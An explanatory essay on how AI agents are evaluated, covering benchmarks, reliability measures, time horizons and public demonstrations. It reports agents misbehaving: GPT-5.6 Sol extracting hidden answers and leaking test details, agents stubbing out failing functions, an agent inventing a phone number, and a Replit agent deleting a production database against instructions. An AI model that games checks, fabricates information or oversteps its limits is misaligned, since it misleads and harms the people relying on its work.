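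METR estimated that someone would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original programmers had taken per task. None of the agent's patches was acceptable as written, but the better ones left perhaps a third of the work to do. These estimates are very rough because they come from only four patches and from people who did not maintain the projects. The tasks were also harder than those in the later study, with human fixes averaging over 500 changed lines compared with 17.

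Agents in the maintainer study had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better instructions could also remove many of the agents' faults. The reviewers worked without *continuous integration*, the automatic checks that a project runs on each proposed change, and the issues were old. Both conditions make the reviews less like ordinary ones, though neither clearly favours agents or humans.

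The size of the gap between passing tests and being accepted also depends on how it is measured. METR estimated the task length, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes if it meant acceptance, a drop of about five-sixths. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are of similar length.

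Agents probably still resolve fewer of a project's bugs unaided than their test scores suggest, but the size of the gap depends on who is accepting the work. Large, long-lived projects have strict rules about documentation and style that a team building a prototype may not care about. METR adds that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code.

### Experts' judgements of other kinds of work

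Most office work has no equivalent of SWE-bench's hidden tests, so evaluators have to ask people whether the work is good. Two large evaluations from October 2025 did this and got very different results.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a person's finished product, such as a report or spreadsheet. For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled model and human products and chose the better one or declared a tie. They judged the product of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, better than or equal to the human one in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

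*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, mostly bought from people who had done them through the freelance marketplace Upwork. Agents received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5 per cent). Evaluators found 45.6 per cent of all the agents' deliverables to be of poor quality and 35.7 per cent to be incomplete. Some agents, for example, delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

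| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs, data analysis |
| Median human time | 5 hours (220-task set) | 11.5 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert finds the work as good as a professional's, or better | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's |
| Best first result | 47.6% | 2.5% |
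| GPT-5's first result | 39.0% | 1.7% |

### Why the two results were so far apart

GPT-5 took both tests, so the choice of models does not fully explain the gap. But the scores are on different scales. A model as good as the experts would win about half of its GDPval comparisons, so 47.6 per cent is close to parity. On the other test, a second competent freelancer would presumably satisfy the client much more than half the time, so parity would require a higher score.

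A stricter standard for accepting work does not explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. In GDPval, a model's usable report still loses if the human's is slightly better. When OpenAI asked more experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost, they judged only about 29 per cent of it bad or catastrophic, and in 23 per cent of ratings they preferred it to the human's. If the 29 per cent figure held for a model that lost 60 of 100 comparisons, only about 17 pieces of its work would be unusable. Counting all usable work as a success would therefore raise GDPval scores and widen the gap between the two benchmarks.

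Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, which suits a language model. Freelance projects often require an agent to operate design software and check its work by eye or ear. Project length seems to matter less. Although models did best in GDPval on tasks that take a person under two hours, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as human working time rises.

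GDPval also gives models unusually complete instructions. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Both evaluations exclude work that depends on talking to a client or colleagues. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these evaluations to go along with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not show that AI can take over whole digital professions.

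Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time experts would save by trying a model first and redoing any failed work by hand. On average, the experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 itself is about 90 times as fast as an expert. It succeeded 39 per cent of the time, and trying it once per task would make the expert 1.12 times as fast, saving about 44 minutes. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time, and trying it first would slow the expert down. These effects were calculated rather than observed in people at work, and the calculations leave out the consequences of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

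### From 2.5 to 41 per cent

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. The Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reported that by 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3 per cent (99 of the 240 projects), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8.

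The rise reflects changes in how the agents were run as well as better models. The original limit was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. It also gave agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it was satisfied or the money ran out. The second agent provided some of the feedback that METR's agents lacked, though this came from another AI rather than the client.

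The Remote Labor Index does not measure how often evaluators would accept a second freelancer's work on the same brief. If they would accept it 80 per cent of the time, METR's adjustment would raise a raw score of 41.3 to about 52.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judgement because nearly all the deliverables failed. Two people who each accepted 3 per cent of the deliverables at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. Agreement will be a better test of the evaluators now that agents succeed more often, though Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliverables become more complex.

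### What changes when an AI does the judging

For each model, OpenAI collected nine expert comparisons on each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total, and each comparison took more than an hour. Because expert grading takes so much time, OpenAI also trained a model to grade the work. Its judgements matched a human expert's 66 per cent of the time, while two experts' judgements matched 71 per cent of the time. The match was weaker on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own output more highly. OpenAI does not treat the grader as a full substitute for experts.

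The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, with AI judges. According to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models work in a common harness and are rated with *Elo*, a system from chess in which a player gains points by beating others. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that a panel of judges compares the products in pairs and that the scale fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600.

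GDPval and GDPval-AA therefore measure different things with the same tasks. In GDPval, OpenAI's experts compare a model's work with a professional's, so the result shows how close the model is to professional quality. A GDPval-AA rating shows only how a model compares with other models. The ratings would stay the same if every model's work became good enough to use but the models' relative strengths did not change.

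An AI judge can also compare agents' work with a human's, but the Center for AI Safety found that this can go badly wrong. It built a judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on four older models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3 per cent. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
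| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could be useful for comparing them. But it overstated the newer models' success rates by a factor of two to three. The Center for AI Safety thinks that the judge, like the agents it grades, has trouble using professional software. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude, untextured 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at it to catch the substitution.

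## Succeeding once, on average and every time

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as good work, an agent's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. A model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that fixes a bug today may fail on the same bug tomorrow. Evaluators have three measures that deal with this:

- *pass@1* is the average success rate on a single attempt.
- *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds.
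- *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

With one attempt the three are equal. With more attempts, pass@k tends to rise and pass^k to fall.

### Two agents that both score 80 per cent

Two hypothetical agents each attempt the same 100 tasks eight times and succeed in 80 per cent of their attempts. The erratic agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every task, regardless of earlier results. The predictable agent completes the same 80 tasks every time and never completes the other 20.

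| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 80% | nearly 100% | 17% |
| Predictable agent | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The erratic agent's pass^8 is 0.8 to the power of eight, or about 0.17. Its chance of failing all eight attempts at a task is 0.2 to the power of eight, or about one in 390,000.

Once a firm knows which tasks the predictable agent can do, it can hand those over and keep the rest for its staff. It cannot divide the erratic agent's work this way, but if a success is easy to recognise, it can rerun the agent until it succeeds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time. A presenter who shows the best of eight recordings is in effect reporting pass@8. Anthropic adds that when a strong model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is usually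 broken.

Real agents fall between these two extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore succeeded at least once on about 67 per cent of the tasks and every time on about 33 per cent. If each attempt had been a coin toss, with six attempts per task, it would have succeeded at least once on about 98 per cent and every time on about 2 per cent. On these tasks, GPT-5 was closer to the predictable agent.

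In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. They proposed it for customer service, where customers with the same request should get the same treatment. Their benchmark simulates conversations with customers and checks the company's database at the end. GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 per cent.

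To estimate these measures, evaluators run an agent *n* times on a task, count the successes *c*, and work out how often a random choice of *k* runs would contain at least one success, or nothing but successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If an agent succeeds in six runs out of ten, six of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two failures and 15 contain two successes, so pass@2 is 87 per cent and pass^2 is 33 per cent. Treating the observed 60 per cent as the true success rate would give 84 and 36 per cent. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. Applying the shortcut to an average over many tasks is a worse mistake, because it would give the predictable agent the same results as the erratic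 one.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A success rate means little without some idea of how hard the tasks are. METR's *time horizon* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. The calculation has four steps.

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it uses an average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeeded.
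2. It runs the agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and checks the results for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and often the length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

In December 2025, on METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. Those two numbers fix the whole curve:

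chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^0.585)

where *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The curve is shallow. It predicts success on about 72 per cent of one-hour tasks and 43 per cent of eight-hour tasks, so the agent neither masters everything below its horizon nor fails at everything above it. Extending the curve to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, a number that depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

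A "time horizon" measures task length by how long people take, though the name can be misread as how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours but might take someone who knows the code much less. The tasks are tidier than most paid work and are scored automatically. METR's maintainer study showed that the horizon can shrink by about five-sixths when success means acceptance by a maintainer.

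### Horizons in 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After moving to a larger set of tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The change raised METR's estimates by 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55 per cent for GPT-5, although neither model had changed. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but those margins are so wide that small differences between models are meaningless.

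Models have since outgrown the larger set too. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had from any other public model in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The horizon depends on what METR does with these runs:

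| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, because the agent has not done the work. But the agent might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability. Discarding the runs avoids that problem but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three values robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judges that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models. Some of those results came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that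 the review did not change its conclusions.

An agent can depart from a test's expected answer without cheating. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in a successor to τ-bench that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

### Whether reliability is improving

METR reports similar trends for its 50 and 80 per cent horizons, and expects similar trends at higher success rates. That might suggest that reliability is improving as fast as ability, but a group at Princeton University, which defines reliability differently, disagrees.

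Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files. The other was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which remained after the exclusion of 24 with errors. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer. They used twelve metrics, grouped under four headings:

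- *Consistency*: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- *Robustness*: how much accuracy survives faults, format changes and rewording.
- *Predictability*: whether the agent's confidence matches its success.
- *Safety*: how often the agent breaks rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm this could do.

An agent's consistency score on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and an even split would score 0. Five failures also score 1, because the researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from ability. Over many runs, the erratic agent would score 0.36 and the predictable one would score 1.

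Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while reliability improved a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent across the 15 agents, but overall reliability, which leaves out safety, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The contrast is smaller when both are measured as shortfalls from a perfect score. The most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate, and the most reliable agent's shortfall is a little under half that of the least reliable.

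The individual metrics are more informative than the total. Most agents cope well with failing tools, but rewording the instructions can reduce an agent's accuracy by up to 24 per cent. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at identifying which answers are wrong. The researchers measure this second skill, *discrimination*, as the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent in the tracker scores 0.54, and the highest score is 0.75.

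These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and 26 tasks is a small set. The researchers have also had to correct their work. Their original formula scored any task with mixed results as zero for consistency, and their harness let agents find GAIA's answers, in one case in a file stored alongside the task. Reports of outcome consistency between 30 and 75 per cent predate these corrections. The range in the tracker is now 55 to 87 per cent, and the researchers still find that reliability lags behind accuracy.

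METR's and Princeton's findings are compatible. An agent's 80 per cent horizon can double because it succeeds at more long tasks, even if its results on the tasks it sometimes fails stay just as inconsistent.

### Does occasional failure rule an agent out?

People sometimes fail at jobs they can do, which weakens some sceptics' argument that an agent cannot do a job because it sometimes fails. In METR's study, maintainers rejected 32 per cent of human patches that their projects had once merged. METR's time horizons don't account for human failure, since the human times come mainly from successful attempts. A forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, instead estimates the task length at which people start to succeed more often than the agent. The result can be absurdly long, as the title suggests, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people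 could do about twice as well as METR's professionals on the longest tasks. Without better data on human failure, such comparisons cannot show whether an agent is more or less dependable than a person.

A fair comparison must also include how much checking each agent needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, asking, for example, whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a target accuracy by sending some of the agent's verdicts to a clinician, then tested it on new cases. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5 per cent. To meet a target of 76 per cent, clinicians had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases but 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's mistakes were easier to pick out in advance.

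The time an agent saves also depends on how long its uncaught mistakes take to fix. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that each take a person an hour, and gets 80 right. Someone spends ten minutes checking each result, catches 18 of the 20 failures and redoes those tasks by hand. This takes 2,080 minutes instead of 6,000, saving 3,920. The two missed errors would cancel that saving if each took more than 1,960 minutes, or about 33 hours, to fix. If nobody checks the work, the firm saves all 6,000 minutes but misses 20 errors, so the agent is worth using only if the average error takes less than five hours to fix. Both calculations should subtract the errors people would have made doing the tasks by hand.

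A typo on an internal web page takes minutes to fix, but other failures are more serious. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted an entire production database despite instructions not to make such changes. Rabanser and colleagues cite this case as a reason to measure the severity of failures as well as their frequency. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably could be a useful assistant but would be an unacceptable replacement for a person. Firms often limit what agents may do unattended.

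The success rate an agent needs depends on the job. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest 99.9 to 99.999 per cent for high-stakes work without supervision. At those rates, an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day would fail between once a day and once every 100 days. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach this level, but acknowledge that they could be wrong, since a straight-line projection of their own data has agents reaching perfect reliability in three years. They expect progress to slow because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

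Demonstrating a very high success rate takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time, an evaluator needs 14 independent attempts without a failure. For a success rate of at least 99.9 per cent, the evaluator needs about 3,000. Even a perfect score on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified is compatible with a failure rate of 0.6 per cent on similar tasks, which would average six failures a day for a firm that runs 1,000 such tasks daily.

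## What a demonstration proves

When a company launches an agent, it usually shows the agent completing a task, and viewers conclude that the agent can do that kind of work. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The event happened as shown.
2. The agent did the work without help, or with only the help the presenter mentions.
3. The result does what the presenter claims.
4. The task is typical of the work the viewer has in mind.

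Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten projects from 2025 and early 2026 in which people gave agents long, difficult tasks and published the results. Each premise is problematic in at least one of the ten.

Viewers of a demonstration often have only the presenter's word that it happened as shown. In February 2026 Derrick Choi of OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had worked on its own for 25 hours and written 35,000 lines of code for a design tool. His report may be accurate, but Kapoor and colleagues list no independent evaluation or live demonstration of the work that readers could check it against.

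Human help can determine whether an agent succeeds. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train a small neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and submitted solutions that gamed the goal. With people guiding it, Claude Code succeeded, and the network could carry out computations absent from its training data. A video of the guided run would have misled anyone who thought the agent had worked alone.

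An agent in a demonstration may get some of its help from software that people wrote earlier. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Claude to reproduce 94 per cent of the programming interface of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, for about $1,100. The agent could check its work against existing tests, and an existing tool, Vite, supplied much of the functionality.

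Cursor's browser shows how a result can fall short of its description. In January 2026, Wilson Lin of Cursor had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents spend a week writing a browser. They produced more than a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites. But users reported that a build failed with 32 errors and that the welcome page hung. The agents had written much of a browser, but it wasn't usable enough to replace people's existing ones.

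Even a genuine, unaided and working result may come from an unusual task. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust how a small language model was trained and test its changes in five-minute runs. In two days it cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by 11 per cent. The improvement is real, but the agent had a single number to improve and knew within minutes whether each change had helped. Many research questions have no such measure and no such quick feedback, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents can do AI research in general.

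### How choosing the attempt weakens the evidence

Even if all four premises are true, a viewer can't tell how often the agent succeeds without knowing how many attempts the presenter made before choosing one to show.

Take a weak agent that succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts and a strong one that succeeds in 80 per cent, with each attempt independent of the others. In 50 attempts, the weak agent has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (its pass@50):

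1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

The strong agent is practically certain to succeed at least once, and the weak agent has a 92 per cent chance of doing so. A presenter with either agent will therefore almost always have a success to show, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the strong agent is only 1 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.1. If the presenter instead announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. A viewer who initially thought the two agents equally likely should put the chance that this is the strong one at 52 per cent after seeing a success chosen from repeated attempts, and at 94 per cent after seeing the announced attempt succeed.

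| Attempts before showing one success | Weak agent has a success to show | Strong agent has a success to show | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| 5 | 23% | nearly 100% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | nearly 100% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 92% | nearly 100% | 1.1 |

Viewers rarely know how many attempts were made. If one attempt and 50 attempts seem equally likely, the ratio is about 1.85, which is much closer to the value in the bottom row of the table than to the value in the top row.

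Announcing an attempt in advance also makes a failure useful as evidence. The weak agent fails 95 per cent of the time and the strong one 20 per cent, so a failure is almost five times as likely if the agent is weak. Publishing all 50 attempts would provide stronger evidence, since the strong agent would succeed in about 40 and the weak one in two or three.

Selection can occur without dishonesty. If 50 people each try an agent once and only the one who succeeds posts a video, the audience sees the same thing as if one presenter had tried 50 times and posted the only success. Presenters can also choose which task to show. An agent that can do only one of 50 tasks may do that one every time, so repeating the demonstration would provide no evidence about the other 49.

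In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to peer review at a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Readers can judge that result because they know there were three entries. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that such papers are cheap to generate, so a developer could submit many and report only the acceptances. Peer review also depends heavily on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been rerun.

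### What one success is enough to refute

One genuine success refutes the claim that no agent can do a task, however many attempts it took. The remaining doubt is whether the success was genuine. Suppose a convincing demonstration would appear with probability 0.9 if some agent could do the task, and with probability 0.1 if none could, because presenters sometimes edit videos or hide help. The likelihood ratio is then 9. If outsiders can run the result and see what help the agent had, the probability of a false demonstration might fall to 0.001, which would raise the ratio to 900.

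Two software projects from 2026 come close to that standard. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how agents wrote a compiler that can build the Linux operating system. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how agents translated Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

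| | C compiler (February) | Bun (May to July) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5, before its release |
| Agents at work | 16 | about 64 at the peak |
| Time | two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost of running the model | just under $20,000 | about $165,000 |
| Size of the code | 100,000 lines | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate |
| Test results | about 99% on most compiler test suites | every test in Bun's own suite |

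#### The compiler

The agents had no internet access. Carlini did not write the compiler's code, but he spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that guided the agents. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he built a system that checked each change before the agents could add it. When the agents started on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having his harness compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files compiled with the new compiler, so each agent could work on different bugs in different files.

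Carlini openly reports the compiler's defects. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own code for that stage took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's in the demonstration video. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. Kapoor and colleagues note that users also complained that it failed to compile "hello world", the traditional first exercise for beginners, without extra setup.

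Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Simon Willison (2026) quotes him comparing it to "a competent textbook implementation", the kind of system a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. Lattner also saw design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests, where a human would have built something more general.

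The project shows that agents can write a C compiler capable of building Linux when a skilled person designs the tests and GCC supplies some of the parts. Anyone can download the code and try it. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because Carlini gave earlier Claude models the same project and reports that they did worse. Opus 4.5, for example, produced a working compiler that could not compile any large real project. The project does not show that agents could replace a team that maintains a compiler for other people to use, and Carlini does not claim that it does.

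#### The port of Bun

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner, Bun's creator, works for the company whose model he used. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For most of the next 11 days, he monitored the agents and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents ran commands that interfered with one another's work. When he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Two other agents reviewed every change, with instructions to look for faults.

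The agents could check their translation against more than 60,000 tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they ran on the new version without being translated. Before merging the code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running. Even so, his July account lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. One came from a check that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs the instruction inside the check, but Rust leaves the whole line out of the version that users receive, so a feature for web developers worked in test builds and broke in the released program.

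Sumner's team has fixed all 19 regressions. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, and Sumner measured it as 2 to 5 per cent faster. More regressions may emerge, because the new version was available only as a preview when he wrote.

Sumner says Anthropic has used the port in Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, although the newest official release was 1.3.14. This finding is good outside evidence that the port exists and works well enough for a widely used product.

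The attempt was also public almost from the start. Within two days, critics had found the code and Sumner was answering them online. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, a blog post, quotes his reply: "There's a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely." Because outsiders would have seen the attempt abandoned, its success is more like the result of a test announced in advance than a clip chosen afterward. It is not known how many other teams tried something similar and gave up.

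Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That is his own judgement, and the $165,000 excludes his time and any costs after the merge. But even if his figures are off by several times, the port refutes the claim that agents cannot do large programming projects.

Both projects had far better tests than most software does. Compilers have public test suites and GCC to compare with, and Bun had its own tests and a complete working version to copy. The two results are therefore strong evidence about large projects where an agent can use tests to check whether it is finished, but much weaker evidence about projects where someone still has to work out what the software should do.

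### How open-world evaluations improve on demonstrations

In an open-world evaluation, the evaluators disclose much more than a presenter usually does. Kapoor and colleagues want them to document each intervention, state clearly and exactly which ability they are testing, publish the agent's logs and report the cost alongside the results, so that readers can check what happened, who did the work and which conclusions the task supports. Nearly all the earlier evaluations in their survey lacked at least one of these four things. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend dry runs to find faults in the harness before the real attempt.

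They followed this advice in their iPhone app trial, the first test of a project called CRUX. They wanted to test whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, so the app could be simple. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had a Mac to work on and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The researchers told it that they were evaluating it and would count any avoidable requests for help. Two dry runs stopped before submitting anything to Apple.

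In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $991 in total. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The researchers had spent about eight hours and another $50 on setup.

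People stepped in five times. Four were due to Apple's security rules, a crash in the harness, and the requirement that a person approve the app's release. The fifth was avoidable because the agent already had the login details it could not find. The agent also invented a phone number when a form asked for one, which was evident from the logs but not from Apple's approval. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and one of the pictures in its App Store listing has obvious formatting errors.

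The success is well documented, since anyone can find the app in the store and the researchers published the logs and described each intervention. It was enough for them to warn Apple, four weeks before publishing, that spammers might soon submit apps in bulk. But at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. The trial also did not test whether the agent could deal with a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections.

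### A shop with real customers

In June 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, named Claudius and running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost a lot of money because it planned poorly, gave excessive discounts and made up information. In a second phase, with newer models and more locations, Anthropic reported a profit every week. But *Wall Street Journal* journalists who set out to trick the agent persuaded it to give the goods away.

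A video of the shop during a profitable week would have been accurate but left out the agent's worst weakness. Unlike someone preparing a demonstration, customers who wanted free goods had a reason to look for weaknesses. The two phases can't show how much the newer models improved the results, because other parts of the experiment changed too. In a third phase, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit, a job that includes hiring human staff.

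### Agents that tried to answer researchers' own questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do AI research when there is no single score to improve. They took the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and asked an agent to write a paper answering it. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

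One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments.

The authors graded the personas paper a 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other paper a 1 ("Strong Reject"). One of them, David Africa, wrote that "the experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand". They liked the literature reviews, though, and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones.

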